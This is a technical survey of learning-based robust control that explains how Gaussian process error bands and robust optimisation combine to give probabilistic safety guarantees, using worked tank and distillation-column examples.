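# Combining nonparametric learning with robust optimisation for provably reliable control

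## The idea: learn the system, then plan for every system the data allow

Control engineering studies how to make a physical system, such as a robot arm or a distillation column, behave as its operators want. The system's state is a list of numbers that describes what it is doing now, such as a position and a speed, or three temperatures. Its input is whatever the operator can set, such as the force of a motor. Constraints are limits that the state and the input must stay within. The controller is the rule that computes the next input from the current state. The survey *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the system with one equation, in which the next state is a function f of the current state, the input and random noise.

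Nobody fully knows f. Engineers can derive part of it from physics, but they have to learn the rest from measurements because it depends on details such as how the weight is distributed inside a parcel that a robot has just picked up. When the formula is clear and only a number or two is missing, such as the parcel's mass, ordinary parameter fitting is enough. When the formula itself is unclear, they can use nonparametric learning, which fits a function to data without fixing its form in advance. It relies on a milder assumption, usually that the function takes similar values at nearby points. Gaussian process regression, a common nonparametric method, gives a predicted value at every point and a standard deviation, which is small near the data and grows away from them.

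Any finite, noisy data set leaves many functions plausible, and together these form the uncertainty set. Robust optimisation is a method for choosing decisions by their worst outcome over such a set. A controller with provable reliability can therefore be built by learning which systems the data leave plausible, then using robust optimisation to choose inputs that are safe for all of them.

### One step with a leaking tank

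Take a water tank. The state x is the water level, with the rim at 1, and the input u is the amount that a pump adds over the next minute. Some water also leaks out and some seeps in, and the net amount g(x) depends on the level in a way nobody knows. The level one minute from now is

x + u + g(x).

The level is now 0.5, and the operator wants the tank as full as possible without an overflow. Past measurements indicate that g is between −0.1 and 0.3 at this level.

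The robust plan uses the worst value in the interval, 0.3. Then 0.5 + u + 0.3 must not exceed 1, so the pump may add at most 0.2. With that input, the next level lies between 0.6 and 1 for any g in the interval. The more obvious plan treats the midpoint, 0.1, as the true value of g. Then 0.5 + u + 0.1 must not exceed 1, so the pump may add at most 0.4. If it adds 0.4 and g is really 0.3, the level rises to 1.2 and the tank overflows.

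The midpoint plan puts the predicted level exactly on the rim, so every value of g above 0.1 causes an overflow. The problem is general, because optimisation uses up whatever room the model appears to leave, and any model error in the wrong direction then causes a violation. The robust plan is safe but leaves capacity unused. If g was 0.1 all along, the tank stops at 0.8.

If the engineer had no measurements and knew only that g lies between −0.6 and 0.6, the worst case would be 0.5 + u + 0.6. This stays within the limit only if u is −0.1 or less, so a pump that can only add water would have no safe setting.

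### When the best fit fails

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, ran the midpoint plan on a harder problem, a system with three states. Without control, each state grows by 1 per cent per step and also gains 1 per cent of its neighbours' values. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the same equations as a toy model of data-centre cooling, with three heat sources that warm each other and a cooling device on each.

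A small error in the fit can be dangerous. Suppose the fit gives a growth factor of 0.99 for one source where the truth is 1.01. If we ignore the neighbours, a temperature deviation that really doubles about every 70 steps is predicted to halve about every 70 steps. If electricity is expensive, a controller designed on that fit will barely cool the source, because the deviation is predicted to shrink without cooling.

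Dean and colleagues repeated the exercise 100 times in simulation. Each time they ran short experiments of six steps, fit the model by least squares, and computed the controller that would be optimal if the fit were exact. With 60 experiments per fit, that controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 cases. In the others the calculation finished normally, and the user could have detected the failure only by running a separate stability test. With the robust design, the optimisation finds no solution when the uncertainty is too large, so the user knows that more data are necessary.

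Even so, when the best-fit controller did stabilise the system in those simulations, it often had a lower control cost than the robust controllers. On an easier system, a mass that a force pushes along a line, *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* reports that a single run of ten samples gave a model correct to three digits and a nearly optimal controller. The noise variance there was only 0.0001, against 1 for the test input, whereas Dean and colleagues used noise as strong as the input. The same article says that best-fit control seems to work quite well in industry, but in 2018 it described it as a great open problem to find reasonable conditions under which such a controller is sure to stabilise the system. The argument for robust design is therefore weak if the aim is a good average result, but much stronger if someone must be able to say beforehand, from the available data, that a particular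 controller will stabilise the system.

### When caution without data fails

In classical robust control, which predates these learning methods, an engineer sets a bound on everything unknown and designs one controller that stays stable for every disturbance within it. Brunke and colleagues say that this usually performs poorly, because the controller gives up performance everywhere to stay stable in a worst case that may be far from the real conditions. *Nonparametric Adaptive Robust Control Under Model Uncertainty* (2022) goes further and states that robust controls without a learning phase can be "overly conservative and even trivial". The tank with the ±0.6 bound is an example.

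How much can data help? Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Learning-enhanced robust controller synthesis with rigorous statistical and control-theoretic guarantees*, give a clean comparison on a simulated distillation column with one unknown curve acting in two places. They measure a controller by its robust performance level, roughly the largest factor by which outside signals can grow into weighted tracking error and control effort, so lower is better. Here is what the engineer knows about the curve in each case, written as the steepest and shallowest lines through the origin that enclose it:

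| Knowledge of the curve | Slopes of the enclosing lines | Performance level |
|---|---|---|
| Prior bound only | −0.9 to 0.9 | 10.56 |
| After 50 noisy measurements | −0.246 to 0.548 | 3.16 |

The learned range was still nearly twice as wide as the true range of slopes, −0.057 to 0.358, yet the guaranteed level improved by a factor of more than three. The guarantee in the second row holds with probability at least 0.999. It also requires an upper limit on how complex the curve is. The researchers set this limit at twice the true value, which was available from the simulation but would not be for a real plant.

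### The argument that joins the two halves

The guarantee follows from a short argument involving the true system f, the uncertainty set S that the engineer computes from the data, and the failure probability δ (delta) that the user will accept.

1. The true system f lies in S with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. The controller works for every member of S.
3. Whenever f lies in S, the controller therefore works on f. So it works on the true system with probability at least 1 − δ.

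Step 1 is a problem for statistics. The probability is over the random noise in the data, and f is fixed. Step 2 involves no probability and is a problem for robust control or robust optimisation. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) sets out the argument this way. Their distillation-column paper turns it into a theorem with a one-sentence proof, because all the work is in establishing the two steps.

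In the tank example, suppose the method that produced the interval from −0.1 to 0.3 captures the true g in at least 95 of 100 repetitions of the measurements. Then the rule "assume the upper end and fill up to the rim" also avoids an overflow in at least 95 of 100 repetitions. It may avoid an overflow more often than the interval captures g, because the controller can also work on systems outside S, though the argument doesn't guarantee this. For example, if g were −0.2, the interval would have missed it, but the input 0.2 would still be safe.

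Step 1 is harder when the tank runs for a whole night, because the level then passes through many values and the controller's actions determine which ones. An ordinary confidence interval that is right 95 per cent of the time at each level separately doesn't give 95 per cent for the night, so S has to contain the entire function g. The work on learning therefore aims for an error band, an upper and a lower curve that enclose g at every level.

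Data alone cannot deliver step 1 either. If nobody has measured the leak at a level of exactly 0.5, measurements at 0.4 and 0.6 do not constrain its value there without an assumption that g changes gradually. Brunke and colleagues point out more generally that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem's formulation. Nonparametric methods replace the assumption of a formula with one about smoothness or complexity. This is an improvement, since a wrong formula can exclude the truth however much data arrives, but the new assumption can also be wrong and is often harder to judge.

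The two steps also conflict, because a larger S is more likely to contain f but harder to control. Fiedler and colleagues note that performance typically degrades as the set grows, and that beyond some size the task may become impossible. They report that practitioners often shrink the set until the optimisation has a solution, using error bands much smaller than the theory supports. The resulting controller may work well, but step 2 then uses a different S from step 1, so the conclusion about the true system no longer follows.

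### How the halves came together

Worst-case reasoning originated in the decision theory of the 1950s, when the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of ranking decisions by their worst outcomes became a standard tool. Robust optimisation became a separate discipline in the 1970s. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) surveys its uses in finance, statistics, machine learning and several kinds of engineering.

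Gaussian process regression is a nonparametric method for estimating functions of unknown shape. Its standard deviation expresses a degree of belief, given a prior, but robust control needs a band that encloses one fixed, true function with a stated probability. Fiedler and colleagues trace the first such band for Gaussian process regression to a 2010 result by Srinivas and colleagues on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown pay-offs. Chowdhury and Gopalan improved the result considerably in 2017.

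Control engineers had tried to connect estimation with robust design before that. Dean and colleagues trace many of the principles behind their method to the 1990s. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) combined nonparametric learning with robust planning for systems with the same structure as the tank. However, it used the learned model only to improve performance and relied on bounds fixed in advance for safety.

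Dean and colleagues (2017) derived the bounds from data. Their method fits a coarse model, bounds its distance from the true system, and solves a robust optimisation problem over every system within that distance. They proved that, with probability 1 − δ and enough experiments, the extra cost relative to a controller designed with full knowledge of the true system shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of experiments. The method is parametric because it assumes a linear system, which for the three heat sources has 18 unknown numbers.

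Matni (2019), one of the co-authors, presented the same idea in a talk as a general design principle, in which engineers use statistics to quantify a learned model's uncertainty and robust control to account for it. He claimed the first guarantees of robustness, safety and performance that extend from a finite data set to the controller. *Nonparametric Adaptive Robust Control Under Model Uncertainty* credits a different 2019 paper with first bringing online learning into robust control. Which work came first depends on whether one counts those guarantees or the use of online learning. The version with a nonparametric model and a computable, rigorous band came later, and the 2021 distillation-column example is an early instance.

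### The order of work

Someone building or checking such a controller can first establish what it must guarantee, for how long, and what the probability refers to. They can then establish the error band, because it determines the uncertainty set. To handle the worst case, an engineer can compute one fixed controller for the whole set, replan at every step with the learned model, or keep an existing controller and check each input it proposes against a margin based on errors from past runs. If the disturbances are random and their distribution is uncertain, the worst case is taken over the possible distributions.

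After the design, the report covers the constants that the theorems take as given, such as the limit on the complexity of the unknown function, and then the remaining assumptions, which someone has to test on the real machine. All of these are needed to judge how much data, caution and computing time the guarantee requires, and whether the guarantee is worth having.

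## Stating what is guaranteed

Before designing a controller, an engineer needs to write down the property it must have, how long that property must last, the failure probability δ the user will accept, and what is random. "The tank is safe with probability 95 per cent" leaves most of this unspecified. It could mean that 95 of 100 nights pass without an overflow. It could also mean that if 100 engineers each designed a controller from their own measurements of the tank, about 95 of the controllers would never let it overflow, while the other five might let it overflow every night.

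### Four properties

A controller can achieve constraint satisfaction, keeping the state and the input within their limits, without solving its task. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of settings that barely move a robot arm. These settings are safe but don't solve the task, so they serve only as a starting point for learning better ones.

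Engineers who allow a small probability of violation commonly minimise the expected cost over all runs, including the failed ones. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, show that this can produce controllers that favour violations, because some failed runs have a low cost. For instance, a quadcopter that crashes early saves battery. They avoid this by minimising the expected cost of the safe runs only.

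Stability means that the state returns towards its target after a disturbance or, if noise keeps acting, stays in a bounded region around it. It does not specify the path the state takes, so a stable controller may push the water level over the rim before bringing it back to 0.9. Stability may also be local. *Probabilistic Robust Linear Quadratic Regulators with Gaussian Processes* (von Rohr, Neumann-Brosig and Trimpe, 2021) proves stability for a linear approximation around one operating point, so its result does not cover states far from that point.

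A model predictive controller plans a sequence of inputs, applies the first part and plans again. Recursive feasibility means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Without it, the controller can reach a state from which no permitted plan exists. If the model used for planning is wrong, the real system can still break its limits even though the planner keeps finding solutions. Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* that updating the model during operation can destroy recursive feasibility.

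A performance level, such as the 3.16 for the distillation column, bounds how badly the controller can do. It does not describe typical performance or imply that the state stays within its limits. Other results compare the controller with the best available one. Baumann and colleagues guarantee a reward close to that of the best setting their algorithm can reach safely from its starting point. This comparison excludes any better setting that lies beyond an unsafe region.

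### What the probability refers to

The argument that joins learning to robust control uses the frequentist reading, in which the system is fixed and the noise in the data is random. In the Bayesian reading, the data are fixed and the unknown system is random. The engineer starts with a prior distribution over possible systems, updates it with the data to get the posterior, and uses the posterior to calculate the probability that the controller works.

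Some design algorithms add randomness of their own. Von Rohr and colleagues draw sample systems from the posterior, design a controller for them and test it on fresh samples. Their guarantee therefore contains two probabilities. With high probability over the draws, the controller has at least a chosen probability of stabilising the system under the posterior. Reducing the risk of an unrepresentative draw takes only more samples, and so more computing time, but improving the posterior requires a better prior or more measurements.

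The randomness can also lie in future tasks. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026), a robot faces planning problems drawn from one distribution, and the guaranteed probability is an average over those problems. The paper stresses that this is "not a per-task guarantee". If 4 per cent of the tasks involve a narrow doorway, a 95 per cent guarantee allows a collision in all of them.

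A guarantee need not involve probability. If the measurement noise has a known hard limit, the bound in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) can fail only if one of its assumptions is false.

A guarantee often has to account for both noise in the data and random disturbances during operation. For the disturbances, *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (2026) defines a controller as uniformly chance-safe if, for every system in the uncertainty set, the probability of any violation up to a fixed time T is at most η. Suppose the uncertainty set misses the true system with probability at most 0.01, and η is 0.02. Then the probability of a violation up to time T, over both the data and the disturbances, is at most 0.03.

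### The case for each reading

Fiedler and colleagues argue that the frequentist reading is the most natural for robust control, because robust control already assumes one fixed, unknown system inside an uncertainty set. They add that their guarantee does not rely on a prior distribution that might be wrong.

The guarantee relies on an upper limit B on the function's norm, which measures how complex the function is relative to a chosen kernel. The kernel expresses how strongly the function's values at two points are related. In *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021) object that a suitable B can be difficult to determine even for someone who knows the function. They also consider the class of functions with a bounded norm unnecessarily small. With the popular squared exponential kernel, this class contains only analytic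 functions, which are so smooth that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. The Gaussian process prior with the same kernel gives this class probability zero.

Lederer and colleagues instead assume that the unknown function is a draw from the prior. Engineers can then shape the prior with rough limits on the function's values and slopes, which they often know for a physical system. Von Rohr and colleagues prefer the Bayesian reading because a worst-case design does not account for which systems in the set are likely. They report better expected performance when the design uses that information, in exchange for a small probability of instability that the designer chooses.

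Suppose that across many tanks of the same type, the net inflow g at level 0.5 follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. An engineer measures g once, with normal noise that also has standard deviation 0.1. The usual frequentist 95 per cent interval is the reading plus or minus 0.196. The Bayesian interval is half the reading plus or minus 0.139. It is nearly 30 per cent narrower, yet over the whole population of tanks it also contains the true value of g 95 per cent of the time.

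For a particular tank, the results are different:

| True g of the tank | Frequentist interval contains g | Bayesian interval contains g |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (typical) | 95% of repetitions | 99% of repetitions |
| 0.3 (unusual) | 95% of repetitions | 41% of repetitions |

The Bayesian interval suits a manufacturer who cares about the whole population and knows its distribution, but the owner of the unusual tank would be much better off with the frequentist one. The frequentist reading is therefore the better choice for a safety claim about a single machine, although it still requires prior judgement. To cover a whole function, it needs the limit B, which is also a belief held before seeing the data. If B is too small, the theorem no longer applies.

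### Is this data set a bad one?

A frequentist guarantee describes the method before the data arrive. Once the engineer has computed an interval, it either contains the true value or it doesn't, and 95 per cent is not the probability that it does. Suppose the engineer knows from the size of the pipes that g lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and an unlucky measurement gives 0.9. The interval runs from about 0.70 to 1.10, so it cannot contain g, even though the method still produces an interval containing g in 95 of 100 repetitions.

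Usually neither the data nor outside knowledge reveals the error. It can also affect control repeatedly, because the controller uses the same uncertainty set every night. If a company fits controllers to 1,000 tanks from separate data sets with δ = 0.05, it should be prepared for about 50 uncertainty sets that don't contain the truth. Some of those tanks may overflow repeatedly, and the theorem gives no way to identify them. The obvious remedy is a smaller δ, which may make the sets only moderately wider. With normal errors, an interval for δ = 0.001 is about 1.7 times as wide as one for δ = 0.05, and it reduces the expected number of bad sets from 50 to 1.

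A Bayesian probability is conditional on the data already observed. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) describes a system that, during operation, keeps updating the posterior probability that its safety guarantee is valid. While this "safety confidence" is above a threshold, the learning algorithm may apply any action. If it falls below the threshold, a safe controller takes over until confidence recovers. The probability is useful for deciding when to switch controllers, but any error in the prior carries over to it.

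### One step or the whole run

Suppose a controller has a 0.1 per cent risk of violating a limit at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

A controller that acts ten times per second reaches this 63 per cent risk in under two minutes.

Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, distinguish stage-wise constraints, which limit the risk at the next step only, from joint constraints, which limit the risk over the whole path. The traditional way to turn stage-wise limits into a joint one is Boole's inequality, by which the probability of any violation is at most the sum of the risks at each step. To keep the total to at most 5 per cent over 1,000 steps, an engineer can allow 0.005 per cent at each. The bound holds even if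 violations at different steps are dependent, but it can be very cautious. If the same few runs violate the constraint at every step, a risk of 0.1 per cent per step gives a joint risk of only 0.1 per cent.

In a theorem, the difference can come down to the position of the words "every step":

- For every step t, the probability that the system is safe at t is at least 1 − δ.
- The probability that the system is safe at every step t is at least 1 − δ.

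*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses recursive feasibility to prove a statement of the first kind that holds for all future time, but the risk still accumulates from step to step. Guarantees about states need the same care. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) states that its one-step guarantee holds for any fixed state, which is weaker than a guarantee for all states at once. It then derives guarantees over several steps.

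The guarantee also depends on how often the engineer refits the model. The main error-band theorem of Fiedler and colleagues holds for all sample sizes simultaneously, so the engineer can recompute the band after each new measurement without raising the total failure probability above δ. Their simpler bound for independent data covers only one sample size. An engineer who planned to use it at 100 different sizes would have to use δ/100 for each to keep the total failure probability below δ.

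An error band keeps the failure probability from accumulating over time. Scampicchio and colleagues use the band to derive a joint guarantee, because every step is safe whenever the band contains the true function. The probability of any failure during a run is therefore at most δ, whether the run has ten steps or a million.

This argument deals with the unknown function, but new disturbances at each step add a separate risk. If they leave at least a 0.1 per cent chance of violation at every step, whatever has happened before, a violation will eventually occur with probability one. Engineers therefore often assume that disturbances are bounded. Cordiano and colleagues show that this assumption isn't strictly necessary if the probability of a first violation at step t shrinks fast enough. Suppose the safety limit is at distance 1 from the target, the system starts at distance 0.1, and the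 expected squared distance halves at every step, as it can when the disturbances weaken near the target. The risks at successive steps are then at most 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, so the total risk over an infinite run is at most 0.02.

In model predictive control, a guarantee for the plan may also not hold for the actual run. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) bounds the probability of any violation over one planning horizon, with a stated confidence over the calibration data. The theorem assumes that the system carries out the whole plan. In practice the controller replans after each step, and Cordiano and colleagues note that this makes the violation probability of the actual run difficult to assess.

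### Taking a theorem apart

In their distillation-column theorem, Fiedler and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, if the design algorithm returns a controller with a certain performance level, then with probability at least 1 − δ that controller stabilises the true system and achieves that level. The table compares the parts of this theorem with those of the theorem by Baumann and colleagues, whose algorithm tunes a robot arm through a series of experiments.

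| Part | Fiedler and colleagues | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Stability and a performance level | Safety of every experiment, and a final reward within a chosen tolerance of the best safely reachable one |
| Time span | Unlimited | All experiments until the algorithm stops |
| What is random | Noise in the measurements of the unknown curve | Noise in the measurements after each experiment |
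| Main assumptions | Independent noise with light tails of known size; a known limit B on the curve's norm; a learned slope range that includes zero | Known safe starting settings; zero-mean noise with light tails; a known limit on how fast reward and safety change between settings |

The first theorem is conditional, so it does not guarantee that a controller exists. The engineer must also divide δ among the unknown parts of the system. With two different curves and δ = 0.001, the engineer must compute each band for a failure probability of 0.0005. In the published example, the same curve acts in both places, so one band is enough.

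Other conditions appear only in the surrounding text. The engineer must be able to isolate the unknown curve and measure its inputs and outputs directly, and the rest of the plant model must be correct. In the example, the researchers calculate the slope range only for inputs between −1 and 1. They mention that robust control can keep the signals in this interval but omit the details. Anyone who uses the result on a real column has to work out those details, because the learned slope range may not hold outside the interval.

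Baumann and colleagues prove safety and near-optimality together, so the single risk δ covers both. Their theorem requires a finite list of possible settings, so the user must choose a grid for a continuous controller parameter. It also assumes that the safety of each setting is a fixed quantity, which the robot measures with noise. The theorem therefore doesn't cover changes between experiments, such as attaching a heavier tool, that could make a previously safe setting unsafe.

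## Turning data into an error band

In the tank, the unknown function is the net inflow g(x) at water level x. The engineer can measure it by running the pump for a minute and subtracting the pumped amount from the rise in the level. Suppose this gives 0.05 at level 0.4 and 0.15 at level 0.6, each with a small error. The controller needs an error band, which gives a range for g at every level the tank may reach during the night, including unmeasured levels such as 0.5. Methods for computing this band differ mainly in what the engineer has to know beforehand.

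### Gaussian process regression step by step

The engineer starts by choosing a kernel k(x, x′), such as the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²)).

Here s is the typical size of the function, and the length scale ℓ is the distance over which its values stay similar. For the tank, take s = 0.2 and ℓ = 0.2. Given N measurements y at the points x₁ to x_N, the calculation runs as follows:

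1. Compute the kernel for every pair of measured points and arrange the results in an N × N matrix K.
2. Compute the kernel between the new point x and each measured point. These N numbers form the vector k(x).
3. Choose a positive number λ, usually the variance of the measurement noise, and solve for the weights w(x) = (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x), where I is the identity matrix.
4. Compute the mean and the variance:

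μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, with the weights from step 3. The variance starts at k(x, x), its value before any data, and falls by an amount that depends on how close the measurements are to x.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, then λ = 0.0004. At level 0.5, each measurement receives a weight of 0.546, so the mean is 0.109. The standard deviation is 0.038. At the rim, which is at least two length scales from both measurements, the mean is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.197, almost the 0.2 the engineer started with.

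### Why the standard deviation alone is not a band

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains that a band drawn at μ ± 2σ does not give the required guarantee, because the standard deviation applies to one point at a time and expresses a belief about a random function. The previous section's Bayesian interval, which so often missed the truth for the unusual tank, is what Gaussian process regression gives with a single measurement.

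The variance formula does not contain y. If the two readings had been −0.3 and 0.4, the standard deviation at level 0.5 would still be 0.038, although such readings would suggest a function that varies much more than the engineer assumed. Leaving out y helps with planning measurements, because a robot can compute the standard deviation along a route before taking it. Jakkala, Wakulicz and colleagues (2026) plan routes this way in *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes*. The drawback for safety is that surprising data do not widen the band unless someone changes the kernel.

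### The function norm

A limit on the function norm excludes functions that swing wildly between two measurements. Take a function built from N copies of the kernel, centred at points c₁ to c_N:

f(x) = α₁ k(x, c₁) + … + α_N k(x, c_N).

The squared norm ‖f‖² of a function f = Σᵢ αᵢ k(cᵢ, ·) is the sum of αᵢ αⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ) over all pairs i and j. Functions of this form and their limits make up the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), so many papers call ‖f‖ the "RKHS norm".

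A limit ‖f‖ ≤ B has two useful consequences. The function's size is at most B √k(x, x), and the change between two points is at most

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B √( k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) ).

*On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) uses this second inequality to explain why the norm measures smoothness. Suppose k(x, x) = 1 and a function equals 1 at one point and −1 at another. If the points are two length scales apart, the norm can be as low as 1.5. If they are a tenth of a length scale apart, it is at least 20. A limit of B = 2 therefore allows the slow change and excludes the fast one. For the tank's kernel, B = 2 means that g stays between −0.4 and 0.4 and its slope is never steeper than 2.

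The norm depends on the kernel, so a curve with a small norm under one kernel may have an infinite norm under another. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) proves one theorem for random draws from the prior and another for functions with a bounded norm, and neither is a special case of the other. A later section covers how to find the bound B for a real machine.

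### The band and its scaling factor

Assume that ‖f‖ ≤ B and that the noise is sub-Gaussian with constant R. This means that, given everything that happened before, each error ε satisfies E[exp(vε)] ≤ exp(v²R²/2) for every number v. Normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation R qualifies, and so does any zero-mean noise that stays between −R and R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x)

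at every point x and after every number of measurements. For λ of at most 1, the scaling factor is

β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ ).

Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, use this band in a model predictive controller, which they test on a simulated quadrotor flying close to the ground.

The term B accounts for how much the function can vary between measurements. The ratio R/√λ compares the real noise with the noise level assumed in the regression, and it equals 1 if the engineer sets λ to R². Half of ln det(I + K/λ) is the information gain, which measures how much the data reduce the uncertainty about the function. A measurement far from all others adds a lot to the gain, while a repeated measurement adds little. The last term, −2 ln δ, increases β when the engineer requires more confidence, but the logarithm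 keeps the increase small. With a single measurement and the constants in the example below, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.0001 raises β by only about a third.

Chowdhury and Gopalan stress that the Gaussian process is only an aid to designing the algorithm. The function need not be random or the noise normal, and measurement locations may depend on earlier results. Control relies on this last property because the controller's actions determine where the next data come from.

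### Where the formula comes from

Each measurement is a true value plus noise, and the mean μ(x) is linear in the measurements. Its error is therefore the sum of an approximation part, which would remain without noise, and a noise part.

**The approximation part is at most B σ(x).** In the RKHS, f(x) is the inner product of f with the kernel function centred at x. The approximation error is therefore the inner product of f with the difference between that kernel function and the weighted sum of the kernel functions at the data. This difference has norm at most σ(x), and f has norm at most B. So σ(x), originally the standard deviation of a random function, also bounds the worst approximation error for any fixed function of norm 1, which is why a Bayesian formula can appear in a frequentist theorem.

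The noise part is at most (σ(x)/√λ) √E, where E = εᵀ K (K + λI)⁻¹ ε and ε is the vector of measurement errors. E is unknown but does not depend on x, so a single bound on E bounds the noise part at every x.

To bound E, Chowdhury and Gopalan use an argument that resembles betting. Take R = 1 and λ = 1, choose any function h, and define

M = exp( Σ εᵢ h(xᵢ) − ½ Σ h(xᵢ)² ).

Think of M as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on the noise according to h. Since the noise is sub-Gaussian, the expected amount never rises. The same is true if the gambler splits the initial unit over all functions h in proportion to their probability under the Gaussian process. The average then has a closed form, exp(E/2) / √det(I + K). The probability that a gambler in such a game ever reaches 1/δ units is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that

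E ≤ ln det(I + K) − 2 ln δ

after every number of measurements. Rescaling gives the formula for other values of R and λ.

### One measurement, and then more

Let k(x, x) = 1, λ = 0.01, R = 0.1, B = 2 and δ = 0.01. With one measurement, K is the number 1 and the determinant is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101. So

β = 2 + 1 × √(4.62 + 9.21) ≈ 5.72.

At the measured point, σ = √(1 − 1/1.01) ≈ 0.0995, so the half-width of the band is about 0.57. The common shortcut of setting β to 2 gives a half-width of 0.20. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.1, that narrower interval misses the true value at this point in 4 to 5 per cent of repetitions, whereas δ limits the chance of a miss at any point to 1 per cent. An ordinary 99 per cent interval for this one point would have a half-width of 0.26, so covering every other point and every later update as well roughly doubles the width.

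Far from the measurement, σ approaches 1 and the band widens to ±5.72, which is useless because the norm limit alone implies that |f(x)| ≤ 2. An engineer should use whichever limit is tighter at each point. If the measured value is 0 and the kernel is squared exponential, the ±2 limit is tighter beyond about a third of a length scale from the measurement.

The choice of λ also affects the width of the band. With λ = 1, β falls to 2.31, but σ at the measured point rises so much that the half-width is 1.64. A small β therefore does not imply a narrow band, and only the product βσ is useful for comparing widths. The theorem assumes a fixed λ, so the engineer has to choose it before seeing the noisy values.

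More data can widen the error band at a point as well as narrow it. A hundred measurements at the same point reduce the half-width there from 0.57 to 0.063. But ten measurements at ten widely separated points raise β to 9.44, and the half-width at the original point grows to 0.94. Dubied and colleagues therefore intersect the bands from successive data sets. This adds no risk, because the theorem covers all sample sizes jointly.

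For the tank, with R = 0.02, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the two measurements give β = 6.24 and a half-width of 0.24 at level 0.5. If the engineer repeats both measurements a hundred times, the noise almost averages out, but the half-width rises to 0.25. Most of the remaining σ comes from the gap between the two measured levels, and β multiplies all of it. One more measurement, at level 0.5, would reduce the half-width to 0.11.

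### How the scaling factor became usable

Srinivas and colleagues wanted to show how fast a bandit algorithm learns, and for that purpose constants hardly matter. In the notation used here, their scaling factor is

√( 2B² + 300 γ ln³(t/δ) ),

where t counts the rounds and γ is the maximum information gain, the largest value that ½ ln det(I + K/λ) can take for any placement of the measurements. Their theorem also requires noise with a hard limit. They print 2B because their B is a limit on the squared norm, a trap for anyone who copies the formula.

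Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis, published in 2012, already contained the ingredients of a much better result. According to Fiedler and colleagues, combining one of its theorems with a later remark gives the determinant formula, but machine-learning researchers rarely used it and some have since rediscovered it. In 2017, two papers extended an earlier inequality by Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors from linear functions to RKHS functions. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) called the earlier band of Srinivas and colleagues "quite loose". Chowdhury and Gopalan obtained

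β = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ),

with λ slightly above 1. Their band holds at all points simultaneously, while a 2016 result by Maillard had covered only one fixed point.

This version still contains γ, a maximum over all placements that is computationally intractable to find exactly in general. In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe replaced γ with the determinant for the points actually measured, which a computer can evaluate directly. The table compares three versions on the single measurement above, assuming zero-mean noise that never exceeds 0.1 so that all three theorems apply.

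| Version | λ | β | Half-width at the measured point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues | 0.01 | 321 | 32 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, for 100 planned measurements | 1.02 | 2.34 | 1.67 |
| Determinant formula | 0.01 | 5.72 | 0.57 |

The original constants give a half-width of 32 for a function that lies between −2 and 2, which is too wide for anyone to have built a controller on. The progress looks smaller in bandit theory, where *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB* (2023) notes that the 2017 arguments improved the guaranteed performance only by logarithmic factors.

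Fiedler and colleagues print the thesis version with 2 ln( det(I + K/λ) / δ ) under the root, but the formula needs the square root of the determinant. The next line in their paper is correct only with that square root, and the betting argument also produces √det(I + K). As printed, the formula gives 6.29 instead of 5.72 for the single measurement. The error is safe because it only widens the band. Dubied and colleagues write σ² where this section writes λ, and their formula agrees with the corrected one.

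For λ above 1, the 2021 formula has an extra N ln λ under the root that the thesis version lacks. This term is negligible when λ is barely above 1, but it is 69 with λ = 2 and N = 100 measurements. The thesis version is therefore the safer default, although Fiedler and colleagues consider the difference negligible in practice.

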